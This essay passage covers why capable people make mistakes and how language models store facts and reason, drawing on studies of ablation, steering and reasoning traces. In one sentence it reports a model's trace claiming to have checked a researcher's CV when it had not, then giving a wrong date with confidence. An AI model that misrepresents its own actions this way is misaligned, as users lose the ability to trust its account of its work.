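Better reasoning could at least have made all four less certain. Brahe could have said that either the Earth stands still or something is wrong with the apparent widths of the stars. Kelvin could have said that the Earth is at most 400 million years old if its interior is rigid. He allowed for uncertainty in his numbers, but a range calculated from one model doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong. William McGee, an American geologist, tried to allow for much larger errors. In 1893 he estimated that the Earth was between 10 million and 5 trillion years old, a range that includes the true age but rules out very little.

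### Are today's theories likely to be false as well?

If such capable people were wrong, the best current theories may be wrong too. The philosopher Larry Laudan made the best-known case for this in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). He listed theories that had explained or predicted a great deal before scientists rejected them, including the theories that heat is a fluid called caloric and that light travels through the ether. He thought that for every successful past theory that scientists still accept as describing real things, one could find about six that they no longer do. He was mainly arguing against the belief that a theory's success shows that it is at least roughly true. Philosophers have extended his argument into the "pessimistic induction", which holds that since most successful past theories turned out to be false, most current ones probably will too.

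Scientists often accept a theory because it beats every rival they can think of, but they may not have thought of the true one. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of the time supported equally well and that later scientists accepted. For example, Darwin thought that parts of a parent's body shed particles that form the same parts in the child. According to Stanford, Darwin did not seriously consider the possibility that parent and child are alike because both grew from the same inherited material.

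Vulcan fits Stanford's description well, because general relativity explains a discrepancy that Le Verrier had already measured. In 1877 the Scottish scientist James Croll raised much the same objection to Kelvin, writing that a physicist's inability to conceive of another source for the Sun's heat did not prove that none existed. In 1899 the American geologist Chamberlin attacked Kelvin's "very sure assumption" that the Earth had once been molten, and suggested that atoms might contain enormous amounts of energy. So scientists can sometimes tell that they may be missing an explanation, and even roughly where to look for it, before anyone can supply one.

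One reply to Laudan is that the parts of a theory that produce its successes tend to survive. Astronomers still use Newton's law to predict Neptune's position, because relativity changes the answer so little at that distance from the Sun. Stathis Psillos has defended this reply in detail, and Rovelli takes a similar view of how Aristotle, Newton and Einstein are related. Stanford objects that people can pick out the surviving parts only in hindsight. Nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves obviously needed an ether to travel through, so they would have named the ether as one of the parts most likely to last.

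Another reply, from Peter Lewis, is that a list of successful false theories does not show that success is poor evidence of truth. The breast cancer example illustrates this if the 1,000 women are replaced by 1,000 proposed theories, cancer by truth, and a positive test by success. Success is then good evidence of truth, yet a historian could still list 89 successful theories that were false. But with these numbers, any given successful theory is probably false, so the reply supports confidence in current theories only if a larger share of the theories scientists now propose are true.

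Ludwig Fahrbach argues that the historical examples are too old. Science has grown so fast that most scientific work dates from after 1950, and the best-established theories, such as evolution and the atomic theory of matter, have survived all of it. This is more reassuring about well-tested theories than about those at the limit of what anybody can measure. The argument also depends on more scientists thinking of more alternatives. Stanford doubts that they will, because modern funding and peer review may favour cautious ideas.

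Laudan's list and the four cases in this section cannot show how often good scientists are wrong, because they were chosen for being mistakes. Historians remember Vulcan because it was a striking mistake by a famous man, but Le Verrier was right about the other unseen planet he predicted. Moti Mizrahi tried to avoid this selection bias by picking theories at random from reference works, and found that scientists still accept most of them. But reference works probably leave out many failed theories that are now forgotten, so the true share may be lower.

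## Does intelligence protect people from error when the evidence is available?

Brahe and Le Verrier needed a measurement or a theory that nobody had yet. But intelligent people also go wrong when the evidence they need is available. Someone who is merely ignorant will usually change her mind when she learns the missing fact. If she learns it and finds a reason to dismiss it, the problem is how she handles evidence. Greater reasoning ability might make her less likely to dismiss the fact, or better at finding reasons to do so.

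### Linus Pauling and vitamin C

The American chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace. In the 1970s, he and Ewan Cameron, a surgeon in Scotland, argued that large doses of vitamin C help people with advanced cancer. According to the medical blog Respectful Insolence (2009), they reported in 1976 that most of 100 terminal patients who took 10 grams a day lived three to four times as long as untreated patients. *The Vitamin C Cancer Study That Started It All* puts average survival at more than 200 days with the vitamin and 50 without.

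Cameron and Pauling chose the untreated patients afterwards, from hospital records. Choosing them this way can create a large difference in survival even if the treatment does nothing. Suppose a patient will die on 1 September with or without treatment, and researchers count survival from the day his doctors give up on other treatments. If they give up on 1 March, he survives 184 days, and if they give up on 1 July, he survives 62. A doctor keen to try vitamin C may give up on other treatments sooner, so his patients will seem to live longer. Cameron and Pauling used 1,000 untreated patients, but a large comparison group does not correct this kind of bias.

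The usual remedy is to assign patients to the treatment at random. In *Vitamin C and Cancer*, Cameron explained that he worked alone in a fairly small hospital and would have needed a decade or more to find enough similar patients. That is a good excuse for not running a randomized trial, but it doesn't make his results more reliable.

The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital, ran a randomised trial instead. *Failure of high-dose vitamin C (ascorbic acid) therapy to benefit patients* (1979) reports that the clinic's doctors randomly assigned 150 patients with advanced cancer to take either 10 grams of vitamin C a day or a similarly flavoured placebo. Neither the patients nor the doctors knew who was getting which. Among the 123 patients whose results the doctors could assess, the vitamin made no appreciable difference to symptoms or survival.

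Pauling objected that most of these patients had already had chemotherapy, which he thought had weakened the immune defences that vitamin C was supposed to strengthen. The objection was reasonable, and the Mayo doctors tested it in *High-dose vitamin C versus placebo in the treatment of patients* (1985), a trial of 100 people with advanced bowel cancer who had never had chemotherapy. The vitamin again did no better than the placebo. Pauling then objected that the patients had stopped taking it when their cancer got worse, whereas Cameron's had continued indefinitely. He accused the Mayo doctors of misrepresenting their trial as a test of Cameron's treatment, and he went on recommending the vitamin.

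Each objection identified a real difference between the trials and Cameron's treatment. Cameron had also started many patients on infusions, which raise the level of vitamin C in the blood far more than tablets do. Researchers have since returned to infusions, for example in *High-Dose Intravenous Vitamin C Combined with Cytotoxic Chemotherapy* by Hoffer, Robitaille and colleagues (2015). But any two studies differ in some way, so a knowledgeable critic can always find another objection. Pauling applied a far stricter standard to the Mayo trials than to the Scottish study, which had a much more serious flaw. Ignorance does not explain his confidence, because he knew about all three studies.

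### Alan Turing and telepathy

The mathematician Alan Turing helped found computer science. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed a game in which a judge questions a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He also answered nine objections to the idea that machines could think. He considered the ninth, extrasensory perception, quite a strong argument. He wrote that "the statistical evidence, at least for telepathy, is overwhelming", and suggested that the players might need a "telepathy-proof room".

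Some respected researchers had reported evidence of extrasensory perception. J. B. Rhine, at Duke University, had found people who seemed to guess hidden cards more often than chance would predict. Samuel Soal, a mathematician in London, had reported similar results under what looked like strict controls.

Turing imagined a telepath who correctly names the suit of 130 cards out of 400, when guessing would average 100. Luck alone would produce a score that high only about once in 2,000 attempts. But the score would not by itself show that telepathy is likely, because the subject might also have cheated or glimpsed the cards. The table below uses invented priors and assumes that telepathy and a flawed experiment would each be certain to produce such a score.

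| Explanation | Prior | Chance of 130 hits or more | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telepathy | 1 in a million | 1 | 0.01% |
| Cheating or a flaw | 1 in 100 | 1 | 95% |
| Luck | About 99 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 5% |

Further high scores would soon rule out luck, but a flawed experiment would remain 10,000 times as probable as telepathy. Only an experiment that made cheating harder could change that ratio. A reader who gave telepathy a much higher prior, or trusted the experimenters completely, could reasonably reach Turing's conclusion.

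Turing erred partly because he could not have known that Soal's records contained manipulated data, which the statistician Betty Markwick showed in 1978. But he did know how badly telepathy fitted the rest of science. He wrote that it seemed to contradict all the usual scientific ideas and that, once somebody had accepted it, believing in ghosts would not be a very big step. Unlike Pauling, he was not defending a belief he liked. "How we should like to discredit them!" he wrote of the phenomena. He accepted telepathy because he thought the statistics left him no choice, although they had ruled out only luck.

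### Favouring one's own side

Psychologists have studied whether intelligence generally makes such errors more or less common by measuring "myside bias", the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in a way that favours one's existing opinions or group.

Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013), in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, describe one such experiment. Some American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the people in the other car in a crash, and 78% of them said the United States should ban it. Other students read the same statistic about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and 51% said Germany should ban it. The gap was no smaller among students with higher scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test that correlates strongly with intelligence tests.

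According to Stanovich and his colleagues, intelligence helps somewhat when the instructions tell people to set their own opinions aside. Intelligent people can therefore avoid the bias, but they seem no more likely than others to notice when they should.

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) went further and argued that ability can make the bias worse. They tested 1,111 American adults for numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and a readiness to use them, then showed each person a small table of made-up results. One version was about a skin cream.

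| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The participants did not see the last column. Many people notice that 223 is larger than 75, or larger than 107, and conclude that the cream works, but a larger share of patients improved without it. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether crime had risen or fallen in cities that banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings for half of the participants, so that the correct answer favoured each side equally often.

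Numeracy helped people answer the skin cream question, which 75% of the most numerate tenth got right. Only 57% of that group got the handgun question right. People did better on the handgun question when the correct answer suited their politics. This advantage was 25 percentage points among people who scored three out of nine for numeracy and 45 points among those who scored seven. That 20-point difference has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could be as small as four.

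Kahan and colleagues suggest that people stop thinking when a quick look at the table gives them the answer they want. When it doesn't, they look harder, and those who are good with numbers are then more likely to find the correct answer. Reasoning this way can even benefit a person, because her opinion about handguns has almost no effect on crime, but she may lose friends if it is unpopular.

### Attempts to repeat the experiment

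Most later studies have not found that numeracy increases the bias. Persson and colleagues published a preregistered replication in 2021, having recorded their analysis plan in advance. Strömbäck, Andersson and two colleagues call it unsuccessful in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (2021), and three of the four also worked on the replication. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand call its results mixed in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023). Apart from their own study, they list one independent success, six failures and three mixed results.

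Kahan replied that some of the failures came from small samples of people who were not typical Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore consulted one of the original researchers about the sample and tested 2,355 people from a representative national panel. Each person saw one of five topics, including gun control, immigration and taxes. People were about nine percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics, so the study did find political bias. But the same increase in numeracy raised accuracy by 11 points whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, people in the less numerate half were 19 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, compared with only two points in the more numerate half. This is the reverse of what Kahan found, although chance could explain the difference between the two halves.

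The effect may also depend on the topic. Strömbäck and colleagues tested about 1,200 Swedes and found that more numerate people were less biased about whether refugees increase crime but more biased about whether gender quotas hurt company profits. A 45-second time limit did not change the bias on either topic.

### Loyalty or different priors?

Even if numerate people did polarise more, they might not be protecting their political identity. Two people with different priors could show the same pattern if both followed the sensible rule of rechecking surprising results.

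Suppose one person thinks there is an 80% chance that a study will favour the handgun ban, and another thinks the chance is 20%. Both glance at the table and get the impression that it counts against the ban. They know that such impressions are right about 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the first person should still think it 63% likely that the study favours the ban, so she has good reason to suspect that she misread the table. The second should think it only 10% likely and has little reason to look again. If the table does favour the ban, the first person will probably discover this, especially if she is good with numbers, while the second will be wrong, even though neither has shown any loyalty to a party.

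In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) found strong signs that people rely on priors in this way. They showed tables about the pandemic to 1,500 Americans and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. On a politically neutral question, 86% read the table as showing that a dry cough was more common with COVID-19 than with flu, although half the tables showed the opposite. In *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, a study of 1,000 adults, Yu and Opfer (2024) found that numeracy increased the bias when they classified people by their earlier opinion of gun control, but not when they classified them by political identity.

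Kahan replies, in a passage Maguire and colleagues quote, that loyalty may also cause the prior belief. A person may believe that handgun bans work because her friends believe it, and then let the same loyalty shape how she reads the table. Measuring priors cannot rule this out. Stagnaro and colleagues found that political identity still made an eight-point difference after they accounted for prior beliefs, so priors probably do not explain all of the bias.

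As in the experiment with arguments about cigarettes, people can reasonably use their prior beliefs to judge what is true, but not to report what a table shows. If they misread the table because of those beliefs and then treat the misreading as new evidence, they will become more confident without having learned anything.

### Paranormal and conspiracy beliefs

On average, people who reason better hold fewer unfounded beliefs. *Paranormal beliefs and cognitive function* (Dean et al., 2022) reviewed 71 studies with about 21,000 participants. Believers in the paranormal tended to rely more on intuition, to do worse at reasoning about "if" statements and to misjudge what random events look like. People who underestimate how often coincidences happen will see more of them as signs of the paranormal.

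*Reflective thinking predicts lower conspiracy beliefs* (Yelbuz et al., 2022) combined the results of many studies and found a correlation of about −0.19 between reflective thinking and belief in conspiracy theories. If scores followed a bell curve, about 42% of people one standard deviation above the mean in reflective thinking would still believe in conspiracies more than the average person does. Reflective thinking includes a willingness to question one's first answer, so it doesn't measure ability alone. Education could also contribute to the correlation by encouraging both careful thinking and doubt about conspiracies.

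Turing understood chance far better than most people, so poor reasoning about coincidences, the most common source of paranormal belief, can't explain his mistake. Reasoning ability protects people from that kind of error more than it protects them from trusting the wrong experimenter.

### When ability corrects errors

Studies of politics also find that ability helps more often than it harms, but not by much. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased*, found that people who were better at resisting tempting wrong answers came closer to following Bayes' rule when they revised their political beliefs. Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind over bias*, asked 504 British people to rate news messages and found only small links between reflective thinking and bias. On political topics, reflective thinking was more often linked to less bias than to more. Cefala, Kartal and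 colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, report that more able people were better at recognising true news that contradicted their own position. But on some topics ability increased the bias, and complicated topics produced more bias than simple ones.

People also do better when the correct comparison is easier to see. Yu and Opfer drew the same numbers as shaded lines of equal length, so participants could compare the shares directly. Accuracy was 75% higher than with tables, whether or not the answer suited people's politics. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, made people choose between competing explanations of the numbers. More numerate people were more likely to choose the correct explanation, even when it contradicted their beliefs. They had the skill to correct themselves but did not always use it until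 they were shown the alternative.

Willingness to look for that alternative is partly separate from ability. PsyPost's *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology* describes a study that presented people with the claim that prestigious American universities conspire to keep out minority students. Liberals were more likely than others to agree, but people who thought more open-mindedly were more likely to reject it.

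These experiments may underestimate how well intelligent people can defend a mistake. A participant reads one table for a minute and chooses between two answers, one of which is clearly right. Pauling had years to think of objections, and no single trial could answer all the ones he might raise. The Mayo doctors did not need to be cleverer than Pauling to find out that vitamin C did not help their patients, because they assigned it at random and hid the assignments from everyone whose hopes might have influenced the outcome.

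## Where do language models hold facts and do their reasoning?

Semantic dementia destroys a person's knowledge of words and objects, and psychologists can test how well the person still reasons. In a language model, researchers can deliberately switch off chosen parts of the network, test what the model can still do, and then restore it. If switching off one part harms recall but spares reasoning, and switching off another does the reverse, recall and reasoning probably use partly different components.

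### Storing and editing facts

Most language models are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of layers. For every word or fragment of a word in the text, the network keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer in turn adds to those numbers. Within a layer, the attention part brings in information from earlier words, and the feed-forward part then processes each position separately. After the final layer, the network uses the list for the last position to predict the next word.

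In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues found that the feed-forward parts behave like a memory of keys and values, as Wang and colleagues recount. Each unit responds to a pattern in the text, called its key, and adds its value to the list of numbers. For example, a unit might respond to phrases about the capital of France and make "Paris" more likely to be the next word. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues changed individual facts in a model by editing feed-forward parameters in its middle layers.

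Editing those parameters is enough to change the model's answer, but the fact could still be stored partly or wholly elsewhere. These studies were about facts, so they left open whether reasoning relies on the same parameters.

### Removing parameters that few texts use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the company Goodfire sorted a model's parameters by how widely the model uses them. Nudging the parameters slightly in one direction makes the model's predictions noticeably worse on average if many kinds of text depend on what changed. If only a few memorised passages depend on it, predictions for those passages may get much worse, but the average hardly changes. The researchers use "curvature" to mean how sharply the average worsens.

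They split the feed-forward parameters into components and estimated the average curvature of each from about 20 million words and word fragments. They then removed the components with the lowest curvature from three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. The table shows how much of its original score the model kept. Each range covers several tests.

| Task | Share of original score kept |
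|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Closed-book factual questions | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Both kinds of factual question require the model to understand a question and produce an answer. The edited model did almost as well as before when the prompt contained the answer, so the edit had mainly reduced its access to stored facts. The effect was larger for rarer facts. Accuracy barely changed on questions such as which city is a country's largest, but fell by 78% on questions about who runs a particular company.

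The result for mathematics is more surprising. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model could still plan the solution. It wrote the same steps as the original and correctly got 80 and 160, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to make 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues do not know whether the model had memorised sums as it memorises facts, or the edit had damaged precise calculating machinery that few other tasks use.

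The edit weakened recall and spared logic, but the researchers did not find an edit that did the reverse, so logic might just be harder to disturb.

### Disabling recall and reasoning separately

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) report effects in both directions in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*. They gave 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions to Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model, and recorded which parts of the network responded differently to the two kinds. They then set the activity of those parts to zero or replaced it.

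| Parts disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall parts | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning parts | −3% | −14% |
| Random parts of equal size | −2% | −2% |

Separate machinery would produce this pattern, but with only 30 questions of each kind, a drop of 15% is at most four or five questions. The questions are also an imperfect test. Some of the reasoning problems asked the model to work out the grammar of a little-known language, such as Chickasaw, from a few translated sentences, which it probably couldn't have done from memory. But others were much easier. One told the model which country Paris is the capital of and which continent that country is in, then asked which continent Paris is in. A model could answer that from memory without using the premises.

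Fartale and colleagues conclude that early and middle layers support recall and deeper layers support reasoning. Their list of layers fits this poorly, since the three that consistently favoured reasoning were layers 1, 2 and 18, while those that favoured recall ranged from layer 3 to layer 25. The abstract also extends the finding to the LLaMA-3 and Mistral model families, but the paper describes experiments only on Qwen and lists the other two as future work.

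### Do lower layers recall and higher layers reason?

Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, reached a similar conclusion about layers by comparing fast and slow answers. They gave 15 models multiple-choice questions. In the fast condition, a model had to reply with a single letter, and in the slow condition it wrote out its reasoning first. They treated fast accuracy as a measure of knowledge and the improvement from slow answering as a measure of reasoning:

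gain from reasoning = share of questions corrected − share of questions spoiled

For the small model Qwen 1.5B, slow answering corrected 13.8% of the answers but turned 17.7% from right to wrong, so accuracy fell by 3.9 points. For the larger Phi 14B, slow answering corrected 10.2% and turned only 4.2% wrong, a gain of six points. The effect varied even more by subject. Averaged over the models, reasoning raised accuracy by 19 points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but lowered it by 1.4 points in history and three in political science.

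To find out where in the network this happens, Yang and colleagues compared the activity of each layer in the two conditions. Activity was similar in the lower layers but diverged in the higher ones, so they concluded that models retrieve knowledge in the lower layers and reason in the higher ones. But the higher layers also prepare the next word, which is a single letter in one condition and the start of an explanation in the other, and that alone could explain the difference. A fast answer can also involve more than recall, since a network can do some calculation before it writes anything.

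Wang and colleagues found that such comparisons can mislead when questions end in different ways. They measured how many of the numbers in each layer were close to zero while Qwen2.5-7B read questions from 24 sets. The lower layers differed from one set to another, but much of the difference disappeared when the researchers added "Answer:" to the end of every question. Fartale's group also measured activity at the end of each question, so the same problem could affect its results.

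Another of Wang's tests held up better. The researchers trained a simple statistical classifier to identify the correct option from a model's internal activity before it began to answer. For Qwen, the classifier beat always guessing the most common correct letter by 69 percentage points on one set of science questions, but by only 18 points on a logic set and 11 on a mathematics set. One explanation is that a model can retrieve a fact while it reads the question but has to do a calculation afterwards. The contrast is not always so sharp, since the classifier's advantage was only 22 points on a set of biomedical questions.

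Wang's group found patterns that accompany recall and reasoning, but it did not disable any parts of a model, so its results don't show which parts a model needs for either.

Wang's comparison of 16 models adds to the evidence that knowledge and reasoning can vary separately. Within a model family, knowledge scores rose more consistently with size than reasoning scores did. Yang's group found a similar pattern. From the smallest Qwen model to one with 32 billion parameters, accuracy on fast answers rose by 25.6 points, while the extra accuracy from answering slowly rose by only 5.4. The second figure somewhat understates the improvement in reasoning, because a model that already gets most fast answers right has fewer left to correct.

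### Steering a model towards recall or reasoning

*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that questions fall along a gradual scale from recall to reasoning. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity at the end of many reasoning questions and many memory questions, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave them a direction along which they could place any question. If recall and reasoning were fully separate in the model, each question should clearly belong to one or the other.

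They also asked GPT-4o to rate how much reasoning each question needed. For LLaMA3-8B, the ratings and the positions had a rank correlation of 0.84. Programming problems, which require both remembering commands and planning how to use them, fell near the middle.

The researchers then pushed the models along this direction while the models answered questions. Pushing Gemma2-9B towards reasoning raised its score on a set of reasoning questions from 29% to 45%, and pushing it towards memory raised its score on a set of memory questions from 38% to 50%. Most of the other gains were much smaller, and a few were zero.

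In one example, LLaMA3-8B was asked for the speed of a sound wave with four times the frequency of a wave travelling at speed v. It reasoned that a quarter of the wavelength means a quarter of the speed, and answered v/4. When the researchers pushed it to rely more on memory, it recalled that the speed of sound in air does not depend on frequency, and correctly answered v. Its faulty reasoning had kept it from using a fact it had already stored.

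### Which training documents shape an answer

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) examines what a model learned from, rather than the inside of the network, to find out how much each training document contributed to a given answer. Retraining a model without each document in turn would take far too long, so the researchers used a mathematical approximation to estimate how much each one raised or lowered the probability of the answer.

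Researchers studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and ranked five million documents from the training text. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points.

The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7% and zero. For 13 of 20 arithmetic problems, the researchers found answers to individual steps in lower-ranked documents, so the answers were not simply missing from the training text.

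The most influential documents for mathematics questions often showed how to solve the problem. For every slope question, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included a formula or computer code for calculating a slope. The same documents also tended to influence answers to other questions of the same type, whereas the answer to each factual question mostly depended on its own set of documents. The models were drawing on what this report calls procedural knowledge, which they had learned from many examples and could apply to new numbers.

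Five million documents are a small sample of the training text. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the documents that mattered for reasoning might be rare ones outside the sample. They think this is unlikely because the highly ranked documents were clearly relevant and mattered for many questions. But they tested only school mathematics, so other kinds of reasoning may depend on training text differently.

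Like Merullo's findings, these suggest that facts depend on something narrow and reasoning on something widely shared. The two sets of findings seem to disagree about arithmetic, which depended on narrowly used parameters in Merullo's model but on general methods in Ruis's. Both could be right if a model learns the method from many documents but does each sum with specialised parameters. The sheep problem fits this explanation, which nobody has tested on a single model.

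If methods and facts come from different kinds of text, developers might teach some methods first. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training models on abstract, structured data before ordinary text improved their later training on language, code and mathematics.

### How a reasoning trace helps a model remember

The evidence so far suggests that recall and reasoning use partly different machinery, though they still work together when a model answers a question. *Thinking to Recall* tested this with questions that need no steps, such as what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The researchers used three models that can answer with or without a reasoning trace. One question set, SimpleQA-Verified, has 1,000 questions about obscure facts, and about 90% of the questions require only one fact.

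All three models did better with a trace. The advantage was often largest when the researchers asked each question up to 100 times and counted it as solved if any answer was right. By that measure, which is generous because it counts lucky guesses, the trace nearly doubled the success of one model, Qwen3-32B, on SimpleQA-Verified. Questions requiring several steps showed no sign of benefiting more than simple ones, so the trace was not helping mainly by breaking questions into parts.

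The researchers then tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first was that a trace gives the network more computation, because a transformer does a fixed amount of work for each word it processes. They replaced each trace with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was equally long. This filler contains no information, yet it raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 0.206 without a trace to 0.262, and on a second set of questions from 0.457 to 0.554. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered. With no trace, the model gave 2019 as the year Pennington entered the Hall of Fame, but with a long enough filler it gave the correct year, 2018.

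On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler improved performance up to about 2,000 tokens (words or word fragments), after which performance declined. No amount of filler matched a real reasoning trace.

The second explanation was that recalling related facts helps the model find the right one. The researchers listed the facts in each reasoning trace, deleted any that gave away the answer, and showed the list to the model with its reasoning switched off. For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, and its reasoning trace listed the kings in order. When the researchers gave it that list without the tenth king, it named him correctly, but when they gave it filler text of the same length, it named the seventh king.

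Over repeated attempts, these short lists recovered most of the benefit of a full trace. Related facts seem to have helped less when the model answered only once. With ordinary traces, it answered about 28% of SimpleQA-Verified questions correctly, only slightly more than with the filler. Related facts may therefore matter mostly for making it possible for the model to produce the correct answer, even if it doesn't do so every time.

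The same process can also produce wrong answers, because the model may invent the related facts. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each fact in its own traces, this time with access to web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41% of the traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26% of those with at least one false fact. On the other set, the figures were 71% and 32%. Hard questions could cause both invented facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different traces for the same question and still found a gap, though a smaller one. Choosing only traces whose facts were all correct would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%.

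### Stored but out of reach

A trace can help in this way only if models store facts that they cannot readily produce. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the article up to the point where the fact appears and asked it to continue without a reasoning trace. To count as knowing the fact, the model also had to answer four differently worded questions about it. Two of these asked for the fact in reverse, such as which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played theirs.

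The best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% without a reasoning trace. Across the models, reasoning traces let them recall 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Wikipedia is a standard source of training text, so models have probably stored a smaller share of facts from elsewhere. Completing an article is also an easier test than answering questions about it, because the surrounding text gives hints.

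Calderon and colleagues also found that models were worse at answering reversed questions than direct ones, but no worse at recognising the right answers to them in a list. Every question in Yang's study was multiple choice, so the models needed less help with recall, which may help explain why reasoning did so little for history and political science.

### Why longer thinking often adds nothing

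Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, seem to contradict these results. They gave 14 reasoning models closed-book questions and made them think for longer. Accuracy did not consistently improve for most of them. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much with no real change in accuracy.

Longer thinking could also produce more false answers. The models could usually decline to answer, but some did so less often when they thought for longer. When gpt-oss-20b thought longer about SimpleQA questions, 95% of its new false answers were to questions it had previously declined. In one trace, it wrote that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", described checking his CV, which it had not done, and then gave the wrong date with fair confidence.

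The two sets of findings are compatible partly because *Thinking to Recall* mainly compares having a trace with having none, while Zhao and colleagues compare longer traces with shorter ones. The findings agree that some thinking can be better than none, and in the filler experiment, extra length also eventually stopped helping.

There is also a limit that no amount of thinking can overcome. Suppose a question asks for a stranger's birthday, which does not follow from anything else. Whatever the model writes depends only on the question, its parameters and chance. Zhao's group expresses the consequence in terms of information theory, and in words it is:

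information about the birthday in the answer ≤ information about the birthday in the model and the question

A reasoning trace can bring out information already stored in a model's parameters, but it cannot add any. If the parameters don't contain a person's birthday, the model must look it up or guess.

The figures from Calderon's study show that the benefit of longer thinking can soon run out. If a model has stored 96 of 100 facts and can recall 66 immediately, a reasoning trace that recovers 40–65% of the other 30 adds between 12 and 20 answers. That leaves 10 to 18 facts that the model has stored but still can't recall, and four that it never stored. A wrong answer after a long trace therefore doesn't prove that the model never learned the fact. The share of facts never stored is probably larger for obscure questions like those in SimpleQA.

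A model can sometimes work out a fact it has not stored from others that it has. For example, if it has stored that a singer was 30 when she won a prize in 2010, it can infer that she was born in 1979 or 1980. Calderon's group found some cases in which a model could answer with a reasoning trace despite failing the storage tests, but these were less common. Some were probably inferences or educated guesses, and in others the tests may have missed a stored fact.

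## Can an AI be built that reasons well and knows little?

If language models recall facts and reason through partly different mechanisms, developers might be able to keep the reasoning and leave out most of the facts. The resulting model would be small and cheap to run, and it would look up any facts it lacked. Several prominent AI researchers and executives have proposed something like this.

### The cognitive core

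Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, calls a model that reasons well and knows little a "cognitive core". In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he argued that pre-training does two unrelated things: the network picks up facts, and it develops small internal algorithms for solving problems. He said of the facts, "You don't need or want the knowledge."

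Karpathy thinks the knowledge may even do harm. A language model can recite a random string of characters after training on it once or twice, which no person could do. People have such poor memories that they have to look for general patterns, whereas a model can rely on what it has memorised and then do badly at anything unlike what is on the internet. He guessed that a very good core might need only a billion parameters, when leading models had about a trillion. He would still teach it some basic knowledge, because you can't "think in your head" if you have to look everything up.

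Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a similar ideal in June 2025. BigDATAwire (2025) quotes him as wanting "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities", with access to every tool and room for a trillion tokens of input. A trillion tokens is about a fifteenth of the text used to train Meta's Llama 3 model. Altman called today's models a "very broken database".

Ilya Sutskever, another founder of OpenAI, puts more emphasis on learning. *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, by the commentator saanyaojha, describes Sutskever's idea of superintelligence as a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that starts with a great capacity to learn rather than extensive knowledge. Since it would go on to acquire knowledge, his proposal is about how a system starts out, while Karpathy's and Altman's are about what it permanently stores.

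In a 2024 post quoted by Simon Willison, Karpathy also explained that developers can't simply train a core from scratch because examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training text. He expected models to grow before they could shrink, because developers would need large models to rewrite that text into a better form for training small ones.

### How much a small model can store

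Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented facts and found that they could store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, that gives

1,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bits = 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes

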